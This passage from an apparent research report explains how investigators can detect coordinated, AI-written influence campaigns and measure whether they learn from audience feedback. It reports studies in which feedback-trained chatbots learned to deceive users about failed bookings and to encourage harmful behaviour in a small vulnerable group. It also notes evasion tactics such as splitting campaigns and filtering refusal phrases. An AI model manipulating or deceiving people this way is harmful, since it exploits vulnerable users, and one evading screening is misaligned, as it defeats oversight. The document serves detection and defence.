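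The same update could have changed a campaign's messages even if its operator had learned nothing from the audience. Anyone using ChatGPT to write posts that weekend would probably have got more flattering ones, until OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions and restored the earlier version. Hackenburg and colleagues also found large differences between versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. That drop in accuracy is more than five times the drop that the researchers' own scorer caused in the Llama models. Before attributing a change in messages to a campaign's feedback loop, an investigator should check when developers released new versions of their models.

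Training on ratings can also change how a model treats a small group of people without changing its messages to everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model over several rounds on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but 2% gave them when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behavior. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the others sound advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

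The researchers chose ratings that rewarded this behaviour and used no real users, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often it would happen. But it suggests that campaign-wide averages could hide the behaviour. If the hypothetical campaign changed its approach to only 2% of recipients, about 20 of its 1,000 daily replies would be different. An investigator would be more likely to notice the change by comparing replies to different kinds of people.

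Models trained to persuade may not tailor their messages much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models information about the person they were talking to added only 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average. Tailoring would help more if people differed sharply in what they rewarded, as Williams and colleagues' simulated users did.

Screening training data can make drift harder to detect. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, a booking chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but began to steer users away from booking. An influence operator who filters out false claims or banned phrases might likewise get a model that manipulates people more subtly.

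### Variety may shrink

Learning might make a campaign's messages more alike, because a system that favours messages that worked should produce fewer of the others. There is little direct evidence for this. Han and colleagues' model repeated its affectionate goodbyes, and the posts in Orlando and colleagues' simulation were slightly more alike when the agents planned together, but neither study tracked how the variety of a campaign's messages changed over time.

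A language model can keep rewording the same argument, so investigators would do better to count the different arguments, tones and calls to action in a campaign than to look for repeated sentences. Some variety should remain, because an operator who still wants to learn has to keep trying alternatives.

### Would a live audience produce the same changes?

Most of the detailed results come from simulated or paid audiences, which may not reward the same messages as social media users do. GPT-4o-mini played El and Zou's simulated audience, and one of the example profiles is a fictional character, Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. A model playing the audience may favour writing that resembles its own. El and Zou also note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts, which would weaken the pressure towards disinformation.

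Hackenburg and colleagues studied real people, but paid them to take part in a survey. Participants could have left after two turns and still received their fee, yet they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers doubt that people would put up with such demanding political conversations in everyday life. On social media, a reply with 25 factual claims might fail to persuade people because they wouldn't finish reading it.

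The sales model's win rate with El and Zou's human judges was almost the same as in simulation, which is some evidence that simulated results carry over to people. However, the check covered only 49 sales scenarios and 38 people, and no political messages.

Systems trained on live responses provide better evidence. Han and colleagues trained a scorer on hearts that users had given in the past. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in how many hearts users gave. Jiang and colleagues raised click rates among real Facebook users. Companies have run such systems for years. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes live experiments on the Chai chatbot platform, where a scorer chose replies and the researchers measured how long conversations lasted and whether users came back.

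The fine-tuned version in the Zurich experiment had poor results, though, which suggests that success with live audiences isn't guaranteed. People also choose to talk to a chatbot, whereas they come across a covert campaign's replies while doing something else.

The live cases are good evidence that a campaign trained on hearts or clicks will drift towards whatever earns them, but much weaker evidence that every campaign will change in a particular way, such as using more facts or more populism. An investigator should first use a campaign's early posts to work out what its own audience responds to, then check whether those features become more common. The directions in the table are starting points, and the last column lists ways the same change could happen without learning.

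| Feature | Relation to the reward | Expected direction | Study behind it | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims per message | Rewarded, if facts persuade this audience | Up | Hackenburg and colleagues | New model version; orders to cite evidence; a news event rich in facts |
| Populist language | Probably rewarded | Up in election messages | El and Zou | Election approaching; new client or candidate |
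| Warm tone and affectionate closings | Rewarded, if the campaign counts hearts or likes | Up | Han and colleagues | Holidays; new instructions for the accounts' personas; model update |
| New posts that resemble earlier successes | Rewarded | Up | Orlando and colleagues | Ordinary users copying a popular post; several accounts following one brief |
| Share of claims that are accurate | Side effect | Usually down, but up after fine-tuning in one study | Hackenburg and colleagues; El and Zou | Breaking news; a harder topic; model update |
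| Flattery and agreement | Side effect that some users reward | Up | OpenAI; Williams and colleagues | Model update; more replies to people who already agree |
| Difference in how the campaign treats a small group | Side effect | Up | Williams and colleagues | The group discusses other subjects or uses another language |
| Variety of arguments and tones | Side effect | Down, on weak evidence | Orlando and colleagues; Han and colleagues | One story dominating the news; a narrower brief from the client |

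## Finding the accounts that belong to one campaign

An investigator has to work out which accounts belong to a campaign before testing whether the campaign is learning, because a single account posts too little to show a change. In the hypothetical campaign, each of the 200 accounts posts about five replies a day. Suppose the share of replies that use the fairness framing rises from 50% one week to 60% the next. One account would go from 17 or 18 such replies to 21, which could easily be chance, but the total across all 200 accounts would rise from 3,500 to 4,200, which is far too large a change to be chance.

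Grouping accounts matters even more if the operator gives each account only one framing. No single account would then change its framing, so an investigator could see the experiment only by comparing accounts.

### Building a coordination network

Investigators usually start with a coordination network, a map that links accounts whose behaviour is suspiciously similar. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe a general method for building one in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*.

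The investigator first chooses a trace, a recorded behaviour that accounts under common control might share. Examples include links, reposted messages, posting times, images and wording. The investigator then drops accounts with too little activity to judge and builds a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a link.

The next step is to score how similar each pair of rows is. Sharing an obscure link is stronger evidence than sharing the day's top story, so a common method multiplies each entry by ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that everyone shared gets a weight of about 0.7, and a link that ten accounts shared gets about 6.9. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two weighted rows. It is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they used the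 same items in the same proportions.

Suppose two accounts have each shared 40 links, including eight of the same ones. If all the links carry equal weight, the similarity is 8/40, or 0.2. To judge whether that is suspicious, the investigator needs a null model, which predicts how much independent users would overlap by chance. If each account picks its links at random from 2,000 rare ones, the expected overlap is 40 × 40 / 2,000, or 0.8 links, and the probability of sharing eight or more is about 1 in 1.7 million. If both accounts pick from the week's 200 most popular stories instead, the expected overlap is 40 × 40 / 200, or eight links, so the same similarity of 0.2 is not evidence of coordination.

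Even an overlap with a 1 in 1.7 million probability of arising by chance isn't conclusive when there are many pairs to check. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 30 would overlap that much by chance. The investigator therefore needs a stricter cut-off or must look for accounts with improbable ties to several others.

Some links are far more popular than others, and some accounts are far more active. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) allow for both by running simulations that randomize who shared what but keep each account's activity and each item's popularity the same. They then count how often a simulated pair of accounts is at least as similar as the real pair. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Chance produced a similarity that high less than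 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

The investigator deletes the ties that chance could explain and looks for clusters among the rest. In the simplest version, a cluster is any set of accounts connected by a chain of ties. However, clustering software will find groups in almost any data. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, examined 26 known operations and nearly always found a group with denser ties than chance would produce, whether or not it was the operation. A dense cluster is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that anyone is running the accounts together.

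### How well this works on known operations

Facebook popularised the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018, when most researchers were still trying to identify bots one at a time. Pacheco and colleagues looked for groups instead and found coordinated accounts in five Twitter case studies. In two of the three where they could check, a bot detector rated most of those accounts as human-like, so judging accounts individually could have missed them. But they chose their cut-offs by hand, for instance keeping the strongest 0.5% or 1% of ties between accounts, and left formal null models to later work.

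Later researchers could test such methods because in 2018 Twitter began releasing posts from accounts it had linked to state-backed operations. Researchers treat these accounts as known campaign members and mix them with ordinary users who posted about the same topics at the same time. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) used such data to compare five traces. The table shows what share of each country's operation accounts appeared in the network for each trace.

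| Country | Rapid reposts | Same reposts | Same links | Same hashtag sequences | Similar text | All five combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12% | 58% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 84% |
| Cuba | 71% | 94% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 11% | 76% | 89% | 70% | 81% | 96% |
| Iran | 22% | 62% | 61% | 25% | 64% | 87% |
| Russia | 34% | 59% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 61% | 85% | 91% | 38% | 77% | 96% |

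No single trace works everywhere, so combining them helps. But ordinary users also appear in these networks, and the investigator still has to tell them apart from the operation's accounts. When Luceri and colleagues ranked accounts by how central they were in the combined network, the average AUC was 0.83. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen operation account ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier trained on labelled examples did better, and 96% of the accounts it flagged were on Twitter's list of operation accounts.

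Other tests had weaker results. Silva and colleagues' best method had an average AUC of about 0.75 across nine operations, but it ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one. About half of the operation accounts weren't active enough to score. Iannucci and colleagues' best median F1 was 0.62 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to an operation with the share of the operation's accounts that were flagged.

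A much simpler rule can also work well. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, linked accounts that posted the same text within a minute of each other, or that repeatedly reposted the same message within a minute. The rule found an average of 74% of the accounts in each campaign. It found more than 80% of the accounts in Russia's campaign aimed at the United States, while wrongly flagging about 1% of comparison users.

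All these figures depend on how Twitter found the accounts, which it has not fully disclosed. If Twitter looked for similar patterns, researchers' methods would score well partly because they repeat Twitter's. Schoch and colleagues therefore included a South Korean campaign whose account names came from court documents, which drew them from secret service agents' laptops. Iannucci and colleagues found that their crudest null models recovered the operations best. They suspect this may be because operations that hide their timing better never made it into the data.

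Larger campaigns are also easier to detect. Iannucci and colleagues define a signal that is zero for independent accounts and grows as the chance probabilities for pairs of campaign accounts shrink. In their idealised model, a standard method detects a group of k accounts among n when the signal exceeds √n/(k − 1). For 200 accounts among 10,000, the threshold is about 0.5, so a typical pair could have a chance probability as high as 0.22, compared with 0.37 for independent accounts. For 20 accounts among the same 10,000, the typical probability would have to be about 0.002 or lower. An operator can therefore make a campaign much harder to find by splitting it into small, unconnected groups.

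### When a language model writes the posts

Schoch and colleagues attribute the traces to human laziness. Hired workers have little reason to write original posts, so they copy. Rewording a message with a language model takes almost no effort, which removes that reason for copying.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested detectors by inserting AI-written campaigns into a collection of about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronised posting failed once a campaign reworded its messages, staggered them or dropped the links. A detector that compared meaning still found loud campaigns, even when their messages were in several languages, but missed quiet ones. In a fully simulated version of the same channels, every detector failed, because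 the simulated channels' ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike than real ones. Tests on simulated platforms may therefore be poor evidence of how well detectors work on real ones.

The campaign's accounts still have to turn up in the right conversations, push people in a consistent direction and run on some infrastructure. The hypothetical campaign posts no links or hashtags, so its best public trace is the set of posts its accounts reply to, but that trace may be weak. When Iannucci and colleagues allowed for each account's daily rhythm, the average signal was 1.61 for reposts of the same post but only 0.44 for replies to the same post, just below the threshold of 0.5 for a group of 200. Combining two independent traces of that strength would in theory be enough, because the threshold is divided by the square root of the number of traces. The actual gain is smaller, since different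 accounts in an operation tend to share different traces.

The accounts in the Zurich experiment would have been even harder to link to one another. Their random posting delays would have defeated a one-minute rule, and they would seldom have commented on the same post because the software chose one reply for each post. An outsider would have had to rely on the text of the comments, while Reddit could also have checked devices and network addresses.

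### The slips that exposed fox8

The best-known network of AI-written accounts was discovered because its operator carelessly let the accounts tweet the stock phrases ChatGPT uses to refuse some requests. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for one of these phrases, "as an ai language model", and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone wasn't enough to identify accounts in the network.

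However, some of the others kept linking to the same three websites. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of them and called the network fox8, after one of the sites. All three domains were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023, and the sites shared a network address. The shared links are only weak evidence that the accounts belonged together, because the researchers had used those links to select them. The accounts' follows and replies are stronger evidence. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the network, and two accounts in the network were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged replies as two accounts in a comparison group that had also posted the phrase.

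The network mostly promoted cryptocurrency, so it was closer to commercial spam than to a political operation. A more careful operator could avoid the same mistake with a simple keyword filter or a model that doesn't refuse.

Software that checked accounts one at a time did badly. Botometer, a widely used bot detector, identified almost none of the fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer averaged the scores that OpenAI's detector of AI-written text gave to each account's tweets. These averages separated the fox8 accounts fairly well from an equal number of human ones, with an F1 of 0.84. But the method also flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts. When the researchers inspected the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious.

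### Detecting AI-written text

Newer detectors do better, especially with several messages from the same account. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models descriptions of real Reddit and Telegram users, sometimes with examples of their past conversations, and told the models to reply as those users would. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the imitations from the users' real messages.

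The highest AUC any classifier reached on single messages was 0.97 on the researchers' own data but only 0.72 on fox8. Averaging the scores over each account's messages raised the best fox8 AUC to 0.99, and 20 messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97. An account in the hypothetical campaign posts 20 messages in four days.

The result may be too optimistic for current campaigns. As Trokhymovych and colleagues point out, the fox8 tweets date from 2023 and come from a network that gave itself away. They also found that messages were harder to detect when they came from the larger of their two models, when the model had seen examples of the user's past conversations, or when they were short. One classifier's AUC was 0.92 for messages under 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150.

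Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, combined text detection with grouping to look for small AI-driven campaigns. Grimme planted GPT-written messages in real streams of posts, then added up a detector's results by user, time window and topic. The method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns. Grimme also applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity.

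The planted campaigns are a fair test because Grimme knew which messages were artificial. Nobody knows which election posts were, and some of the growth may come from ordinary people using AI to write. The election findings are therefore more useful as leads than as a count of campaigns. Text detection generally helps most after other evidence has linked a group of accounts and the investigator wants to know whether AI writes their messages.

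### Genuine movements

Grassroots movements are the hardest case because their members do coordinate. Schoch and colleagues tested their rule on #allesindenArm, a German campaign in which people posted personal messages encouraging others to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Participants posted identical messages within a minute of each other about as rarely as random users did.

That is encouraging, but those participants wrote their own messages, and movements that give supporters a tool or ready-made text can look very different. On one day before the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster Pacheco and colleagues found was 404 accounts posting through "Backfire Trump", an app that called for stricter gun control in varied wording on its users' behalf. The accounts were clearly acting together, but people who sign up for an advocacy app aren't necessarily hiding anything. A movement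 that gave its supporters an AI writing tool today could leave much the same public traces as an influence operation.

People with the same interests share the same obscure links, so they can still look coordinated under a null model that accounts only for activity and popularity. A better check is to compare the suspected group with ordinary users who are just as active and interested in the same topic. In one study described by Iannucci and colleagues, evidence that different states were coordinating their operations disappeared once the researchers included ordinary accounts. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, found that their classifier became less accurate when applied to legitimate communities or operations absent from its training data.

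In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's test, the meaning-based detector raised false alarms unevenly across political perspectives, so an investigator relying on it could accuse one side's supporters more often. Before calling a cluster an influence operation, an investigator needs evidence of deception as well as coordination. Signs of deception could include invented identities, stolen photos (many fox8 accounts posted other people's selfies), or platform records showing that supposedly separate people share devices.

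### How grouping errors distort later measurements

An investigator who misses campaign accounts at random mainly loses data. Finding 148 of the 200 accounts, or 74%, would leave about 740 replies a day, with roughly the same mix of framings as the full campaign. Systematic gaps are much worse. Suppose half the accounts use only the cost framing and half use only the fairness framing. An investigator who groups accounts by similar wording might find only the fairness half and conclude that the campaign never varies its message.

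Grouping accounts by wording can also hide a campaign's learning over time. If the campaign moves its accounts one by one from arguments about cost to arguments about fairness, each account that switches will seem to leave the cost cluster, and the accounts that remain will look unchanged.

Wrongly included accounts can create the opposite error. Suppose the campaign uses the fairness framing in exactly half its replies every week. In the second week, a news story draws 50 ordinary people into the dispute. They post as often as the campaign's accounts and use the fairness framing 90% of the time, and the investigator mistakenly groups them with the campaign. The group's fairness share rises from 50% to 58%, even though the campaign hasn't changed. With thousands of replies a week, that false drift would easily be statistically significant.

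Investigators can reduce both errors by deciding which accounts belong before analysing the messages, using traces that the feedback loop is unlikely to alter, such as follower links or shared infrastructure. They can then track the same accounts through the whole period and repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser membership list. If the drift appears only with the looser list, the doubtful accounts are probably causing it.

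## Measuring whether a campaign's behaviour has changed

Once investigators have settled on a list of accounts, they can check whether the accounts' behaviour has changed. Impressions are a poor guide. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, an analysis by the online network research company Graphika, found no notable decline in Russian bot activity after strikes on data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, although viral posts claimed that the bots had fallen silent.

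### Setting a baseline

A baseline is a record of how the accounts behaved before the suspected change. For the hypothetical campaign, two weeks would provide about 14,000 replies and cover a couple of weekends and several news stories. The investigator should save replies as they appear, because if the operator deletes unsuccessful replies, those collected months later will be mostly successes from the early weeks, which could hide a real improvement.

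Before looking at the later messages, the investigator should write down which features to measure and which way they expect each to move. Anyone who tests 1,000 features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about 50 to appear to change by chance, even if none has really changed. One practical approach is to explore the first few weeks of messages freely, choose a short list of features, and test them only on messages nobody has looked at yet.

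If a language model labels each reply as a cost or fairness argument, the investigator should hide the dates from it and use the same version throughout, because an update to the model could make an unchanged campaign appear to drift.

The replies from the two periods should also come from similar situations. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four small language models write 11,520 replies using eight political personas, each a short description of ideology, style and tone. The models answered 180 posts from r/changemyview in one condition and counter-arguments to those posts in the other. Depending on the model, 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to the posts were extreme, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to counter-arguments. The models and personas were the same in both conditions, so a campaign that starts to attract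 more arguments may look more extreme without having learned anything.

### How much campaigns vary without learning

The personas were otherwise steady. Olejnik scored how closely each reply followed its persona's ideology, then divided the standard deviation of each persona's scores by their mean. The median ratio was about 0.058, so a persona's scores typically varied by only about 6% of their mean across topics, models and conditions. The replies also depended more on the persona than on the model. Olejnik suggests that such excessive consistency could help defenders spot automation.

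A campaign with fixed personas could therefore provide a stable baseline that makes drift easier to see. But one of the four models that wrote the replies also scored all of them, and no human checked the scores. A campaign could also learn without changing its personas or their ideology, for example by moving from arguments about cost to arguments about fairness.

Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, turned each account's history into a string of symbols for its actions, such as posting or replying, and its types of content, such as links or images. They split the strings into segments and measured how much each segment differed from earlier ones. Genuine users changed moderately, while bots tended to change either very little or a great deal. Accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways. A classifier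 using only these patterns had an average F1 of 0.88 across 32 state-linked campaigns, compared with 0.76 for the best of three established methods.

Change can thus help expose a campaign, but even a lot of change is poor evidence that the campaign is learning. The fox8 accounts switched between types of content more than human accounts did, yet the network was crude enough to post ChatGPT's refusals.

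### How many messages a test needs

Suppose the fairness framing rises from 50% of the hypothetical campaign's replies to 80%. The number of messages an investigator needs from each period is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after the change. The value of z₁ depends on how often the investigator will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of z₂ depends on how often the test should catch a real change, and is 0.84 if it should do so 80% of the time. The first term is then (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The term in square brackets is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, and the denominator is 0.3² = 0.09. The result is 7.85 × 0.41 / 0.09 = 35.8, so the investigator needs 36 messages from each period.

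An investigator who checks 1,000 features can use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each feature at 0.005% instead of 5% raises z₁ to 4.06 and the first term to about 24. The calculation becomes 24 × 0.41 / 0.09 = 109.3, so the investigator needs about 110 messages from each period, about three times as many as for one feature.

The size of the change matters much more. To detect a rise from 50% to 55%, the investigator would need about 1,560 messages from each period when testing one feature, or about 4,770 with the correction for testing 1,000 features.

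The campaign posts 36 replies in less than an hour, but the formula assumes that messages are independent, and replies from the same hour often concern the same few posts. If the sample contains ten replies from each thread, and the correlation between replies in a thread is 0.2, the investigator needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many messages, or about 101 instead of 36. A sample spread over many threads and days is better.

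### Catching a gradual change

Comparing two periods works well if the investigator knows roughly when the change happened. A bandit algorithm may shift the campaign a little each day, with no obvious dividing line. Factories have a similar problem with machines that slowly slip out of adjustment, and often use a cumulative-sum rule to catch them:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

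In this rule, x_t is the measurement on day t, such as the share of replies that use the fairness framing, and μ₀ is the baseline average. The allowance k is the amount above the baseline that the investigator ignores each day. S_t is the running total of the excess over that allowance, and S_(t−1) is the previous day's total. The total starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of low days can't cancel out a later rise. The alarm threshold is h, called the "decision interval" in the documentation for the statistics program JMP.

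Suppose the investigator labels 100 randomly chosen replies each day. With a baseline of 50%, sampling error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The investigator sets k at 2.5 points and h at 25. The fairness share then rises by one point a day, from 51% on the first day. Ignoring sampling error, the total stays at zero for two days, then rises to 0.5, 2, 4.5, 8, 12.5, 18 and 24.5. On the tenth day, when the fairness share is 60%, the total reaches 32 and triggers the alarm. Comparing consecutive days would have shown only a one-point difference, far too small to notice. The last day on which the total was zero roughly dates the start of the change.

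A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a real change. One way to choose h and k, according to documentation from the software company SAS, is by the average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. With the settings above, the average run length is about 930 days if nothing changes and about 10 days if the share suddenly rises by five points.

Those figures hold only if all daily variation comes from sampling error. Real campaigns also vary with the news and the day of the week, so an investigator should base k and h on how much the baseline days differed. The rule as written catches only increases, and catching decreases requires a second running total.

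### Comparing whole texts

A campaign can also change in ways the list of features doesn't cover. To look for such changes, an investigator can use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A two-sample test then checks whether the texts from two periods could plausibly have come from the same source.

One such test uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. The investigator calculates the average similarity between pairs of texts within the first period, adds the same average for the second period, and subtracts twice the average similarity between texts from different periods. If the averages are 0.60, 0.64 and 0.55, the result is 0.60 + 0.64 − 1.10 = 0.14. If nothing has changed, the result should be close to zero. The investigator then shuffles the texts between the two periods many times, recalculating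 the statistic each time, to find out how large a value chance could produce. It is safer to shuffle whole days than single replies, because replies from the same day tend to be alike.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this statistic to check whether commercial services were running the models they advertised. The researchers measured similarity by counting the positions at which two answers had the same token, instead of using embeddings. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical altered model about three-quarters of the time. When the researchers tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the original models.

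Such tests can mislead because the same model can look like two models when it runs on different software, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports. The test also almost never detected a substitute model that gave only a fifth of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer method that allows for legitimate differences in how companies run a model. With a few hundred requests, it can detect a service that uses a different model for 10% of its answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts whose answers change greatly after even a tiny change in the model. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest comparable method.

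All these methods require the tester to choose the prompts, which someone reading a covert campaign's public replies can't do. If the campaign's replies differ between two periods, that may be because its accounts were answering different posts. But an investigator can run the tests regularly on popular AI services and log when each one changes. If the campaign's messages changed on the same day as a popular model, the model's developer may have caused the change.

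Simpler text features have a similar limitation, because a difference in them can't tell an investigator whether the model or the prompt has changed. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compared the distributions of features such as word count, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. In samples of 22,000 texts, one of its tests detected a difference of 4 or 5 percentage points in the share written by a second model, but missed a difference of 1 point. The approach was also designed to detect hidden changes to a prompt, and the researchers tried it on a model with an added instruction to be "the darkest and saddest LLM ever".

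### Changes with other causes

News can change the arguments that a campaign and ordinary users make in the same direction. Suppose the campaign's fairness share rises from 50% to 80%, while the share among ordinary users replying to the same posts rises from 50% to 65%. The campaign's share has risen only 15 points more than ordinary users' share. Detecting that difference requires about 310 messages from each group in each period (7.85 × (0.25 + 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.15²), almost nine times as many as a simple before-and-after comparison of the campaign alone. The campaign must also not have influenced the ordinary users. If they have begun to copy its arguments, the comparison will understate how much the campaign changed.

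In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) measured such background drift by simulating 30 language-model agents discussing eight claims, with and without campaigns trying to influence them. They scored the agents' opinions from −1 for complete rejection to 1 for complete acceptance. Even without a campaign, the average opinion moved by as much as 0.15 in either direction. For the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, this drift accounted for about two-fifths of the total change in opinion when two campaigns competed.

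Nasim and Fay could subtract the drift because they had matching runs with the same network, personas and starting opinions but no campaign. An investigator studying a real platform has no matching run. The simulation measured artificial agents' opinions, so its figures don't apply directly to a campaign's messages. But the variance of those opinions also fell by 29% to 45% on every topic without any campaign, so a loss of variety can't be taken as a sign of learning either.

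Campaigns also commonly change their behaviour in response to moderation pressure. *Russian and Chinese malign influence actors are working smarter*, by the security contractor Two Six Technologies, compares inauthentic accounts on X in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Median posts per day roughly halved for pro-Russian accounts and fell from 45 to 17 for pro-Chinese ones. The company thinks better bot detection is probably pushing operators to make their accounts behave more like people. If so, the operators are adapting to the platform's moderation, which is different from learning what persuades an audience.

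The audience gave them little to learn from in any case. The typical account received one like, share or other engagement for every 3 to 50 posts, according to the company's summary, *More Sophistication, Less Slop*.

The fall in volume may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Two Six trained a separate classifier for each country and year. On average, 86% of the accounts the classifiers flagged were inauthentic, and they found 83% of the inauthentic accounts of the kind they were trained to detect. The company argues that using the same method each year makes the results comparable, but the classifiers may have picked out somewhat different kinds of accounts from year to year. The median would also fall if X removed the busiest accounts, even if none of the others slowed down.

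Removals can change a campaign's message in the same way. Suppose 100 of the hypothetical campaign's accounts use only the cost framing and 100 use only the fairness framing. If the platform removes 75 of the cost accounts, the fairness framing's share rises from 50% to 80%, although no account has changed what it posts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* describes one large takedown, of a network that criticised US data centres. Tracking only the accounts active throughout would avoid mistaking a removal for a change in behaviour.

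A campaign's behaviour can also change because its operators receive new orders. Positive messages about the United States from pro-Russian accounts fell by 82% between 2025 and 2026. Two Six attributes the shift to Moscow's disappointment that President Trump had not forced Ukraine to end the war on Russia's terms. A new employee who rewrites the prompts can cause a similarly abrupt change, and outsiders will seldom hear about the change in staff.

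New model versions are easier to check for, because developers usually announce them, but a model can also change without an announcement. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) examines how a service can change its configuration while the model's name, including its date, stays the same. Investigators could catch unannounced changes by keeping their own log of test results.

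### Clues to the kind of update

If a change remains after these checks, its pattern gives some clues to how the operator made it. A bandit that shifts traffic between fixed variants changes how often the campaign uses each framing, but not the messages within it. In that case, the fairness replies from the sixth week should look much like those from the first. If their wording has changed too, the operator may have edited the prompt, retrained the model or switched to another one.

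Sudden changes in behaviour across many accounts at the same time suggest that the accounts share a prompt or a model. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) describes a tool that uses a similar signal to find hijacked accounts. It learns each account's usual behaviour, then searches for groups of accounts that post similar messages, many of which don't fit that behaviour. The tool could process a tenth of all public Twitter messages on one computer.

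Evidence of a change is also stronger if several features move together. Fisher's method, which Dima and colleagues use, combines the results of independent tests by adding up the logarithms of their p-values and multiplying the total by −2. Three p-values of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 are weak evidence separately, but combine to give 0.018. However, text features are rarely independent. Longer replies tend to contain more claims, for instance, so an investigator could easily count one change twice.

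The most useful clue to a weight update is a change in how the accounts write about topics the operator never tested. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code, then asked it to continue Wikipedia paragraphs. After only 42 training steps, their test distinguished the new model from the original more than half the time. If the hypothetical campaign's accounts also chat about football to seem genuine, a weight update based on the local dispute might change their football posts.

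| Kind of change | Wording within each framing | Topics the operator never tested | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift between fixed variants | Stays the same | Stay the same | Often gradual |
| Prompt edit | Usually changes | Stay the same unless they share the prompt | Sudden for all accounts that use the prompt |
| Weight update by the operator | Usually changes | Often change | Sudden, or many small steps |
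| New model version from the developer | Usually changes | Often change | Sudden, and visible to other users of the model |

This is weak evidence for an outside observer. An instruction to write more warmly would affect the football posts too if every account used the same prompt. An operator who retrains the model every few hours, as Cursor does, might produce changes as smooth as a bandit's. Switching to a different model could look like retraining the old one. An outsider might rule out a simple shift between fixed variants, but can rarely show that the operator trained a model.

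### Leaked prompts and signs of the model

An operator's mistakes sometimes reveal the prompt itself. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in the pro-Russian operation Storm-1516, many of which imitated real news outlets. Fifty of the sites contained traces of the model's instructions or other signs that a model had written the text. One article began with a model-written, ten-point checklist confirming that the article was a French rewrite of the source, omitted its references to other media, condemned the French and Ukrainian presidents and described Vladimir Putin positively.

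The instructions also matched measurable features of the articles. On average, 11% of sentences in the propaganda articles contained quotations, compared with 32% in ordinary French news articles. An instruction to leave out other media might produce this difference, but the two sets of articles also differed in many other ways.

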